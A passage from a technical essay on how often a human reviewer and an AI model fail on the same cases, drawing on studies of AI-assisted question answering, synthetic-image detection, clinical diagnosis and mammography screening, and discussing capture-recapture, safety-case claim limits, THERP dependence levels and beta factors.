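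Other people answered the same questions with help from one of two models. Sonnet suggested three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table, calculated from the published shares, compares each kind of committee with the model that helped it or would have helped it.

| Committee and model | Committee wrong | Model wrong | Both wrong | Product | Covariance, in points | Correlation |
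|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, with Sonnet | 37.5% | 34.7% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 9.0 | 0.39 |
| Shown Sonnet's suggestions | 38.3% | 34.7% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 14.3 | 0.62 |
| Unassisted, with Gemini | 37.5% | 36.6% | 23.4% | 13.7% | 9.7 | 0.41 |
| Given Gemini's smaller questions | 35.5% | 36.6% | 28.6% | 13.0% | 15.6 | 0.68 |

Gemini's help made committees slightly more accurate, but the share of questions that both they and Gemini got wrong rose by 5 percentage points. Most of the committees' new correct answers were on questions Gemini got right. On the questions Gemini got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36% to 22%.

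Shi and colleagues' records do not show whether people were assigned to the three conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The models they scored also differed slightly from the assistants, because on two of the eight sets only the scored models could search the web. Still, shared errors increased with both kinds of help, as one would expect if people adopted some of the assistants' mistakes.

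On the questions that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, the covariance between unassisted committees and Sonnet was positive within seven of the eight sets of tasks, so it does not come merely from pooling easy and hard sets. The exception was a set of 58 questions about bias, where the difference from zero amounted to less than one question.

Two of the sets show again why the raw covariance can mislead. On questions about deceptive messages, the committee and Sonnet were each wrong about 53% of the time, and both were wrong on 38.5%, compared with 28.4% under independence. On the robot tasks, the committee was wrong on 15.3% and Sonnet on 21.7%, and both were wrong on 11.7%, compared with 3.3% under independence. Sonnet was wrong on about three quarters of the robot tasks that the committee got wrong. The covariance is larger for the deceptive messages (10.1 points against 8.4),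 but the errors are more strongly correlated on the robot tasks (0.56 against 0.41).

Combining misses and false alarms in one covariance hides how the committee and Sonnet differed on each type of error. Among robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, the committee refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committee accepted. If a refusal from either were enough to stop a task, adding Sonnet to the committee would have stopped only those two additional unsafe tasks. Sonnet contributed mainly on safe tasks, correctly accepting 15 that the committee refused. Using those corrections would require a rule that lets Sonnet overrule a refusal.

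When people and models err on different cases, combining them helps only if the system has a way to act on the right answer. Someone who always knew whether to trust the committee or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of all questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing, Shi and colleagues tried to use confidence to choose between people and models. Even when the best rule for each combination was chosen after the fact, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

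### A person or another model as the second channel

The test questions allow a fairly clean comparison between people and models because the three channels had similar error rates: 33.0% for Sonnet, 35.1% for Gemini and 35.4% for the unassisted committee. Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong on 25.1% of the questions (correlation 0.60), while Sonnet and the committee were both wrong on 20.9% (correlation 0.41). If the errors had been independent, each pair would have been wrong together on about 12%. Replacing Gemini with the committee therefore removed less than a third of the excess over that rate.

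Assistance eliminated this advantage. Committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions had a correlation of 0.62 with Sonnet, about the same as Gemini's.

The results for the photographs are similar. Gemini 3 Flash missed 42% of the synthetic images. If errors were independent within each generator, Flash and Gemini 3 Pro would both miss 32% of these images, while Flash and a person would both miss only 20%. Part of the difference arises because people missed 35% of the synthetic images and Gemini 3 Pro missed 46%. The person would also reject over a third of the real photographs, while Gemini 3 Pro rejected none, so which partner is better depends on how harmful a false alarm is.

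All four models missed the same 38.8% of synthetic images. If their errors were independent, all four would miss about 9% together. Differences between generators alone would raise that to 29%, so about two thirds of the excess over 9% comes from the generators whose images people also find hard. The rest may come from similarities in how developers train models, or from differences in difficulty among images from the same generator.

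Other comparisons of models found strong dependence, as the experiments with coding agents did. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from different questions.

Choosing a very different model reduces shared errors but does not make the models' errors independent. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks and measured how much more often than chance two models gave the same wrong answer. This excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most as for those whose writing differed least. Their estimate of chance uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the remaining excess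 reflects questions that are hard for every model.

### Different errors on the same hard cases

Some researchers conclude from such data that people and models fail differently, others that hard cases are hard for both. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) supports both conclusions. The study compared physicians with five language models, all now outdated, on 2,133 written case descriptions. Each model listed its five most probable diagnoses, while physicians gave either a single diagnosis or a ranked list. A failure here means the correct diagnosis was not among the top five.

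Zöller and colleagues emphasise that when a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, a physician often did list it, in 30% to 38% of cases. The physician therefore failed in 62% to 70% of those cases, compared with 49% overall. The best model failed in 34% of cases, and it and a random physician both failed in about 24%, compared with the 17% expected if their failures were independent. The weakest model and a random physician both failed in about 34% of cases, compared with an expected 26%. The covariance is about 7 percentage points for both models, and the correlation is about 0.3, as it was for the photographs.

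A physician can therefore be right on a third of the cases a model gets wrong and still fail more often on those cases than usual. A second channel is worth having because it catches some of the model's failures, but multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate how often both fail on the same case.

"Failing differently" can also mean giving different wrong answers to the same case. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same first diagnosis more often than a physician and a model did when both were wrong. Different wrong answers help a system that combines many opinions, because the wrong diagnoses are spread over several answers while the correct ones agree. They don't reduce the number of cases on which the physician and the model both fail, and they don't help with a yes-or-no decision.

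A correlation can also be low because people vary. In the photograph study, people's and models' miss rates across the six generators had a correlation of 0.99. If differences between generators were the only source of dependence, however, the errors of one person and an average model on individual images would correlate at only about 0.25, and those of two random people at 0.13. Even for the hardest generator, a random person spotted nearly half of the synthetic images, so an image's difficulty is a poor predictor of whether a particular person will miss it. Much of the diversity a person appears to add is therefore variation between people, or from one moment to the next, and need not reflect any special ability to see what models miss.

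If so, combining several people's answers should remove many of their individual slips, and the errors that remain should overlap more with the model's. The medical data fit this. The best model failed in 49% of the cases where one physician failed, and in 68% of the cases where the combined list of five physicians failed. Five physicians and the best model still failed together less often, in about 15% of cases compared with 24% for one physician and the model. But independence would have given 7.5% for the five, so their joint failure rate with the model was twice the product of the separate failure rates, compared with 1.4 times for one physician.

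The same effect appears in Shi and colleagues' questions about cultural knowledge when the human answers become more accurate. An average individual answered 60.2% of the questions correctly, and a committee of three answered 71.0% correctly. Sonnet and the individual were both wrong on 17.9% of the questions, and Sonnet and the committee were both wrong on 16.3%. Most of the errors that voting removed were on questions that Sonnet had answered correctly.

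The proportion of a model's evidence that people already have will not necessarily fall as the model becomes more capable. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) considers an AI that draws an increasing number of clues at random from a fixed pool. On average, the proportion of its clues that a given person already has stays the same, because it depends only on how much of the pool that person knows. Training on different material can change this proportion. Even if the proportion stays the same, a better model may still reduce joint failures by making fewer errors.

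### Mammograms and medical reports

Evidence on medical images is thinner. Amoei and colleagues state that mammogram lesions that are difficult for radiologists to diagnose are also difficult for AI, citing *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024). That study used 729 cancers from an Australian screening programme. In each case, two radiologists had passed the woman's previous mammogram as normal. Experts who reviewed those earlier mammograms judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and that the radiologists had missed them. The better of two AI models failed to flag 17.0% of these missed cancers and 10.5% of the rest. The other model failed to flag 20.2% and 12.8%.

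This may not be a direct measurement of shared difficulty, because the radiologists and the models may have judged different images. The better model also flagged 88.8% of the cancers that experts could not see on the earlier mammogram even in hindsight, which suggests that Jiang and colleagues tested the models on the later mammograms, on which screening found the cancers. If so, the study shows that cancers people once overlooked tend to be harder for AI to detect later, but it does not show how often AI would have caught them on the mammograms that the radiologists passed.

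Jiang and colleagues also asked two radiologists to draw a box around each cancer. The better model missed 4.5% of the cancers where the boxes matched almost perfectly and 9.2% of those where they matched poorly. The radiologists knew that every woman had cancer, so their disagreement measures how hard a tumour is to locate, which is only a rough guide to how often radiologists would miss it. The statement by Amoei and colleagues is therefore plausible, but the study does not fully support it.

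A later study, *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), found clear differences between the cancers that people and AI miss. It examined 15 cancers that a commercial program missed and at least one radiologist flagged, and 11 that the program flagged and at least one radiologist missed. The median size was 9 mm for the program's misses and 21 mm for the radiologists'. Tumour size therefore does not explain every miss in the same way for both channels. But the study included only cancers on which people and the program disagreed, which excludes any that the program and every radiologist missed. Such a sample cannot be used to estimate a covariance, and it will make the two channels look more different than they are.

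Small samples are a further problem. In *Extraction of clinical findings from mammography and breast ultrasound reports* (2026), a person and a language model each searched written reports for clinical findings. The person missed three of 40 findings, all of which the model found, and the model missed one. If their misses were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be 0.075, so finding none is no evidence for or against independence.

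Larger collections of suitable readings already exist. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compares one AI program with 1,258 British screening readers. Of 318 breasts with cancer, the program flagged 282 and the readers flagged 278 on average. Given these totals, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 11.3%. The researchers could calculate the actual rate for the program and a random reader by taking the share of readers who missed each of the 36 breasts the program missed, adding up those shares, and dividing by 318.

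## Records from services where a person and a model both check

A screening service produces far more readings in a year than most of the studies above, from ordinary patients and radiologists doing their usual work. But it normally investigates only women who have been flagged. If a radiologist and a program both miss a cancer visible on a mammogram, nobody orders a biopsy, and the woman's records look the same as a healthy woman's.

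### The missing fourth cell

Lehnen and colleagues could fill in only three of the four cells for the cancers in their German study:

| | Program flags | Program passes |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one radiologist flags** | 92 | 13 |
| **Both radiologists pass** | 10 | unknown |

Lehnen and colleagues report that the two radiologists and the program together caught 100% of the cancers, but the count could include only cancers that at least one of the three had flagged. They acknowledge that their follow-up was too short to find cancers diagnosed later. A log of disagreements would also omit cancers that all three missed. It would list the 10 and the 13, which are single failures, but it would be the same whether the fourth cell held no cancers or 50.

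Some comparisons can be made without the fourth cell. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system read the same mammograms. One radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), according to the 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. This ratio can be calculated without knowing the true number of cancers, because dividing both counts by that number would not change it. The ratio shows which arrangement catches more cancers, but not how many both miss.

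### Estimating joint misses from the overlap

A common shortcut estimates the fourth cell from the other three. Biologists use the method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, they conclude that the first catch was about a tenth of all the fish. In screening, the cancers that the person found play the part of the marked fish, and those that the model found are the second catch:

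estimated total = (found by the person × found by the model) / found by both

The formula assumes that the model is as likely to find a cancer the person missed as one the person found. The difficulty models give good reason to doubt this assumption, which is called unconditional independence.

In the earlier example with easy, middle and hard cancers, the person finds 924 of 1,000 cancers, the model finds 942 and both find 890. The estimated total is 924 × 942 / 890, or about 978. Together they find 976, so this implies that both miss about 2. The true number is about 24. The estimate is too low because the model finds 96% of the cancers that the person finds but only 68% of those that the person misses.

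The shortcut can also rank models in the wrong order. The example includes another model that has the same miss rate but is strong on the hard class. For that model, the shortcut gives an estimate of about 5 joint misses, when the true number is about 3. A hospital that relied on these estimates would choose the original model, which leaves seven times as many cancers undetected.

Applying the method to each class separately solves the problem in principle. In the hard class, the person finds 20 cancers, the model finds 15 and both find 6, which gives the correct total of 50. But the analyst has to know which class each cancer belongs to, and the counts are small. If chance made the overlap 4 or 8 instead of 6, the estimate would be 75 or 38. Dividing the cancers into classes also can't reveal those that neither channel can find. Adding 20 of those to the example would not change any of the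 three counts, so the estimate would stay the same.

For the German study, the method gives an estimate of 1.4 cancers missed by both the radiologists and the program (10 × 13 / 92). Lehnen and colleagues cite earlier data showing that double reading in the German programme caught about 70% to 72% of cancers. At that rate, the radiologists, who flagged 105 cancers, would have missed about 43. Even if those 43 included all ten that only the program flagged, both would have missed about 33.

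### Cancers diagnosed after a negative screen

Some of the missing cases are found later as *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen but before the next one is due. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, used these cancers to fill in all four cells. They ran a commercial program on mammograms that pairs of Norwegian radiologists had read without it between 2004 and 2021. The table counts an examination as flagged if the program's score for it was in the top 10%.

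| | Program flags | Program passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found at screening** | 5,546 | 431 | 5,977 |
| **Interval cancer** | 692 | 1,120 | 1,812 |
| **Total** | 6,238 | 1,551 | 7,789 |

If every interval cancer counts as a miss, the radiologists missed 23.3% of the cancers and the program missed 19.9%. Independent misses would give a joint miss rate of 4.6%, but the rate was 14.4%. The correlation between their misses is 0.58, higher than in most of the studies of separate judgements described earlier. A capture-recapture estimate from the other three cells would have been only 54 joint misses, compared with the 1,120 counted.

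However, many interval cancers were not visible at screening, and some may not have existed yet. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31% of them. At that rate, about 560 of the Norwegian interval cancers would have been visible. The program flagged 692, so the counts alone can't rule out that it flagged every visible one, though that is unlikely.

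Tumour characteristics suggest that some of the 1,120 grew quickly after the screen. Among invasive interval cancers, 39% of those with program scores in the lowest 70% had the most aggressive grade, compared with 25% of those with scores in the top 3%. Hovda and colleagues conclude that cancers missed by both radiologists and AI tend to be fast-growing.

Other problems make 1,120 too low. The program scores the whole examination, so a high score may come from a harmless feature elsewhere in the breast. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a Norwegian review of 46 interval cancers, a program marked the cancer's location in 16 and only other locations in 11. Flagging 10% of examinations at random would also catch about 10% of interval cancers, or 181 of the 1,812.

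An interval cancer can also occur after a radiologist has flagged the mammogram. At least one radiologist had flagged the mammogram in 51 of the 147 interval cancers with scores in the top 1%. In 21 of those 51 cases, the clinic had recalled the woman for further tests and found no cancer. Although the service failed in these cases, the people and the program did not fail jointly at the first reading.

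### How follow-up changes the joint miss rate

British data show how much the result depends on which later cancers are counted. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*) ran Google's program on mammograms from 115,973 women and followed their records for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. The program flagged 91.3% of the cancers found at screening, 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of the cancers found in the next round. The table is calculated from these shares and treats the decision after double reading as a single channel.

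| Cancers counted | Number | Service misses | Program misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 876 | 0% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Also interval cancers | 1,212 | 27.7% | 27.1% | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Also next-round cancers | 2,001 | 56.2% | 45.9% | 42.1% | 25.8% |

The same readings therefore give a joint miss rate of 0%, 21% or 42%. The 0% figure is certainly too low because it leaves out every cancer the service missed. The 42% figure is probably much too high as a measure of misreading, because many cancers found three years later would have been invisible or absent at the first screen. Only 58% of the program's correct alarms on interval cancers marked the exact lesion, so its own miss rate would be higher if an alarm had to mark the exact lesion to count as correct.

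American data show a similar contrast. According to RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* (2025), a program correctly located 84% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only about a third of interval cancers. The difficulty models predict this contrast, although tumours that grew after the screen would produce the same pattern.

An update to a program may also mostly improve its detection of cancers that people already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares two versions of one product. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, down from 45.0%. A service that sent every case with the highest score for further tests would have missed about as many cancers with either version. The capture-recapture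 estimate of joint misses would still have fallen by more than half, because it falls when the program misses fewer of the cancers that radiologists find.

### Trials in which radiologists use AI

In the Norwegian and British comparisons, the program did not affect anyone's care. The largest randomised trial of actual use is MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary double reading with a system in which a program determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

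There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, describes this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its aim of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%.

The share of cancers caught at screening, out of all screen-detected and interval cancers, rose more clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The AI group therefore had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening, but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. If these estimates are close to the truth, most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would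 probably have been found in a later screening round, and others might never have caused harm.

Lauritzen's comparison of 270,974 women screened before and after a programme introduced AI shows the same pattern. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen, fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers, while detection at screening rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000 women. These figures imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods, so the percentage fell because the total number of cancers grew.

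Before-and-after comparisons can also mix the effect of AI with other changes. In an earlier Danish study, *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening* (2024), the median time between screens was 845 days before AI and 993 days with it. Tumours in the second group had almost five months longer to grow, so radiologists would probably have found more of them even without AI.

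None of these interval cancer rates separates joint misses from other failures. In MASAI, the program might have given a mammogram a low score before a radiologist passed it, or marked a tumour that radiologists then dismissed. Either would count as an interval cancer, but only the first is a joint miss. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that the team was reviewing which interval cancers radiologists had missed and whether they had been visible. The team was also running the program on mammograms from the control group. Since those radiologists had worked without AI, this could fill in all four cells for separate decisions, as in Norway.

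Other large projects have less complete results. PRAIM, the study of AI in German screening, included 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Neither PRAIM nor ScreenTrustCAD appears to have published interval cancer results. Complete follow-up in England's new trial would take until about 2032, because screening lasts three years and women are invited every three years.

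### Re-checking cases that both passed

A service can estimate how many cancers both channels missed without waiting for later diagnoses. It draws a random sample of the cases that both channels passed and has someone recheck them without knowing the earlier answers. If the sample contains a tenth of the passed cases, the estimate is ten times the number of cancers found, provided that the recheck finds every cancer in the sample. The sample has to be large because joint misses are rare.

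The proviso is important. Suppose that the second check in the three-class example is another radiologist reading the same mammograms, with the usual miss rate in each class. That radiologist would catch 92% of all cancers but only about 11 of the 24 that both channels missed, because 21 of those 24 are in the hard class. The estimated joint miss rate would then be less than half the true rate. A re-check works better if it uses information that the original channels didn't have, such as another kind of scan.

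*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) describes 18 cancers diagnosed after a negative mammogram in American patients with previous breast surgery or biopsy markers. Nine were found because high-risk patients also had an MRI scan, and eight because someone felt a lump. The program had given ten of the mammograms a raised score but had marked the right place in only three, so both it and the radiologists had missed the other 15 cancers. The study is unusual in counting joint misses by location, but 18 cancers from a special group of patients can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary screening.

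There are larger studies of MRI after a negative mammogram, but the women in them were not necessarily chosen at random. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, which offered extra scans to women an AI system had rated high-risk. Women who had the scan were over five times less likely to experience an "early detection failure". This is good evidence that the scans helped the selected women, but it can't show how many cancers remained among women the AI had rated low-risk.

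The same problem affects audits that concentrate on suspicious cases. Amoei and colleagues recommend that reviewers check cases with particular warning signs, such as inconsistent answers from a language model, instead of a fixed share of all cases. This probably finds more errors per hour of work, but reviewers won't check a case that the person and the model both pass confidently and that shows no warning sign. Amoei and colleagues also want hospitals to keep recalculating the joint error rate from samples of cases with confirmed answers. These samples have to include randomly chosen cases on which the person and the model agreed.

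### Difficulty and behaviour in ordinary use

Even with complete follow-up, a service could not measure the difficulty of a single case, because it usually has only one or two readings of each mammogram. When one of two radiologists misses a cancer, the share of radiologists who would have missed it could be 10% or 90%.

Once radiologists see a program's output, the records no longer contain what they would have decided alone. A randomised control group shows how radiologists decide alone on average, but not what they would have decided for a particular woman. Recording their decision before the output appears preserves that information, but seeing the output may still influence their decisions on later cases. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the program's scores at the consensus conference may have affected their radiologists' later readings.

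Records show how channels behave with a service's own patients and equipment. Kelly and colleagues also ran their program alongside normal screening at 12 London sites, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016, and in 2023 it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, more than twice the rate of the first human readers. The researchers noticed this after about two weeks and adjusted the threshold. If the program had instead started missing more of the cancers that radiologists also miss, the share of women it flagged might hardly have changed, and the extra interval cancers could have taken up to three years to appear.

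## Estimating the joint failure rate for a safety case

Suppose a radiologist and a model read the same mammograms separately, and a case goes to a consensus conference if either flags it. The safety case, the documented argument that this arrangement is safe enough to use, must include an estimate of how often both miss a cancer. Counting joint misses directly takes years, because many of them surface only as interval cancers. A hospital that wants to start using a model will therefore usually have to estimate this rate from separate measurements of the radiologist and the model.

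### Multiplying within classes

Littlewood and colleagues describe how to do this for two programs. The assessor divides the cases into classes that do not overlap and together cover every case, measures how often each channel fails in each class, and calculates:

claim limit = sum over all classes i of P(class i) × P(A fails | class i) × P(B fails | class i)

In the earlier example with easy, middle and hard cancers, the joint failure rate is 2.42% of cancers. Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives only 0.44%.

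The three quantities can come from different sources, so the estimate doesn't require observing any joint misses. A cancer registry can provide the share of cancers in each class, including those diagnosed between screens. Radiologists can read a set of old mammograms with known outcomes to estimate their miss rate in each class, and the hospital can run the model on another set to estimate the model's.

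The classes can be based on anything that affects how often a channel fails. Littlewood and colleagues mention the operating mode of a plant and night and day shifts. For mammograms, an assessor might use tumour type, breast density and the make of the scanner.

The choice of classes can greatly change the claim limit. If the assessor merged the middle and hard cancers into one class, the person would miss 30% of that class and the model 25%, and the limit would fall from 2.4% to 1.5%. With a single class for all cancers, it would fall to 0.44%. In both cases, the pair would still miss the same number of cancers. A developer who wants a low figure therefore has a reason to use few classes, so the assessor should fix the classes before seeing the results and check whether a finer division raises the limit.

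### Why the result does not cap the risk

A claim limit is the lowest joint failure rate that a regulator should let a developer claim. Littlewood and colleagues expect the true rate to be higher, because cases within a class still differ in difficulty, and those that are hard for one channel will tend to be hard for the other.

The table shows how much this could matter. It splits the example's hard class into two equally common halves and keeps the average miss rates at 60% for the person and 70% for the model.

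| Hard class | Person misses in each half | Model misses in each half | Joint miss rate over all cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves equally hard | 60%, 60% | 70%, 70% | 2.4% |
| Same half harder for both | 90%, 30% | 95%, 45% | 2.8% |
| Different halves harder | 90%, 30% | 45%, 95% | 2.0% |

The claim limit is 2.4% in all three rows. The second row is the most plausible for two programs from similar teams, but the third is harder to rule out for a person and a model, because they may struggle with different features of the cancers in a class. In van Winkel and colleagues' study of discrepant recalls, for instance, the tumours the program missed were typically much smaller than those the radiologists missed. But Shi and colleagues found a positive covariance between people and a model within seven of eight sets of tasks. Positive dependence within classes is therefore the safer assumption,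 but if it is wrong, the claim limit may not be a lower bound on the true rate either.

An assessor who wants a guarantee can apply the limits on the joint rate to each class. Within a class, the joint rate can't exceed the lower of the two miss rates, so the joint rate over all cancers is at most 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 5.3%. In the hard class, the two miss rates add up to 130%, so at least 30% of those cancers must be joint misses, which is 1.5% of all cancers. From the class rates alone, the assessor can conclude only that the joint rate is between 1.5% and 5.3%. Since the model alone misses 5.8%, the guaranteed benefit of adding the radiologist is half a percentage point. Claiming more requires evidence about dependence within the classes, and the most direct evidence is a count of joint misses.

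The pair can also fail after one of them raises a correct alarm, so the joint rate is only part of its failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues assume that the system always acts correctly on an alarm from either program, but a consensus conference can dismiss a correct alarm. If the joint miss rate were 2.4% and the conference dismissed 5% of the cancers that reached it, the arrangement would miss 2.4% + 0.976 × 5% = 7.3% of cancers, most of them through dismissal.

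### How many cases a claim needs

If the true joint miss rate is 2.42%, a study of 1,000 cancers will find about 24 joint misses. Chance variation in that count gives a standard error of about 20% of the estimate. With 24 joint misses, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3.4%. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a study needs about 167,000 women to collect 1,000 cancers. Halving the standard error takes four times as many women, or about 667,000, which is nearly the size of the new English trial.

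Multiplying within classes requires fewer cancers because researchers can deliberately collect more of the hard ones. With 200 cancers from each class, each read once by a radiologist and once by the model, the standard error of the claim limit is about 7% if each class's share is already known. This error doesn't include any difference between the claim limit and the true rate. If the same half of the hard class were harder for both channels, the true rate would be 2.8%, but a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of 2.4%. Distinguishing 2.8% from 2.4% by direct count would take more than 7,000 cancers.

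Claims about very low failure rates need far more evidence. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 consecutive cases without a failure. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a run would be 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰, or about 1%. A rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 cases. Engineers completed a test of that size for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, where the requirement was originally 1 in 10,000. The regulator eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, after an analysis showed that the risk would still be tolerable.

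For the radiologist and the model, only women with cancer count as cases, so 4,600 cases would require screening about 767,000 women. The pair in the example misses about one cancer in 41, so it would fail such a test almost at once, and no amount of testing could support a claim that it misses only 1 in 1,000.

A second channel can, however, strengthen a safety case more than its average effect suggests. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which adding a second program only halves the average failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but the failure rate that an assessor could certify with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. This happens if most programs share a few faults and the bad programs' additional faults affect different cases. A model that reads alongside a large group of radiologists could similarly protect patients from an unusually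 weak reader, even if it does little to improve the average reader's results.

### Dependence levels from nuclear power

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long had to estimate how often one operator makes a mistake and a second operator, who checks the work, misses it. A standard reference is the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann published at Sandia National Laboratories in 1983. Its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence between two actions. The analyst chooses a level by judging, for example, how close the actions are in time and space. A formula then converts *k*, the ordinary failure rate of the second action, into its failure rate after the first action has failed.

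For the three-class example, the table uses the formulas as given in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026). The model's reading counts as the first action, and *k* is the person's overall miss rate of 0.076.

| Level | Formula | Person's miss rate after a model miss | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.076 | 0.44% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.12 | 0.71% |
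| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.21 | 1.2% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.54 | 3.1% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 5.8% |

The person in the example misses 42% of the cancers that the model missed, which falls between "moderate" and "high". An analyst who chose "moderate" would predict half the true joint rate, and one who chose "high" would overestimate it by about 30%.

The method's advantage is that it needs only one failure rate and a judgement about dependence, not joint data. It also limits extreme claims unless the analyst chooses zero dependence. It assumes that the second action fails at least one time in 20 when the first has failed, so the analyst can't credit a second check with reducing failures more than twentyfold.

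The numbers in the formulas have little behind them. Yang and Park write that the handbook assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. They therefore propose estimating the degree of dependence from counts. All five formulas have the form

failure rate after a first failure = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*

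where *d*, the degree of dependence, is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. Solving for *d* gives:

*d* = (failure rate after a first failure − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

Yang and Park tried this with student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, *d* ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rested on only one or two joint failures in at most 16 trials, so the exact values mean little. They took *k* from another handbook method because every action in the experiment might have been affected by an earlier one.

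The same formula applies to the larger studies of people and models described earlier. In the table, the model is the first channel.

| Person and model | Person's error rate overall | Person's error rate when the model is wrong | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| German screening, average radiologist | 23.5% | 31% | 10% |
| Photographs, majority of people and of models | 25.6% | 45% | 26% |
| Three-class example (invented) | 7.6% | 42% | 37% |
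| Case descriptions, one physician and the best model | 49% | 70% | 41% |
| AI safety questions, unassisted committee and Sonnet | 37.5% | 63% | 41% |
| Norwegian screening, two radiologists | 23.3% | 72% | 64% |

The German figure is too low because it leaves out cancers that nobody flagged. The Norwegian figure is probably too high as a measure of misreading, because many of the interval cancers were not visible at screening. The other three real pairs fall between moderate and high. "High" therefore seems a sensible default for a hospital without joint data, and "low" seems too optimistic. But the people in all these studies were wrong in more than a fifth of cases, so the results may not apply to pairs that rarely fail.

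THERP describes a sequence of actions, so its result for two parallel channels depends on which one the analyst puts first. If the analyst treats the person's reading as the first action instead, "high" gives a joint miss rate of 4.0% rather than 3.1%. "Complete" gives 7.6%, which is impossible because the model misses only 5.8% of cancers. The levels also start at zero dependence, whereas the full range of probabilistic dependence, with which Herberger and Boring compare them, includes negative dependence. An analyst using THERP therefore cannot give credit for a model that is strong where people are weak.

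### A fixed share of common failures

Another shortcut comes from hardware. The *beta factor*, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its partner, such as a flood or a loss of power. If two similar components each fail with probability *q*, then approximately:

P(both fail) = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

With *q* at 5% and β at 10%, the joint failure rate is 0.7%, mostly from the shared causes. That is almost three times the 0.25% expected if failures were independent.

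IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, provides a checklist for choosing β. The checklist has 37 questions about eight kinds of defence against common failures, and each answer adds to a score that determines β, according to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. An engineer can therefore estimate β before the system has failed. But the method covers only hardware-related common failures, according to the summary in Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*. An engineer can tell by inspection whether two devices share a power supply, but not whether the same tumours are hard for a radiologist and a model.

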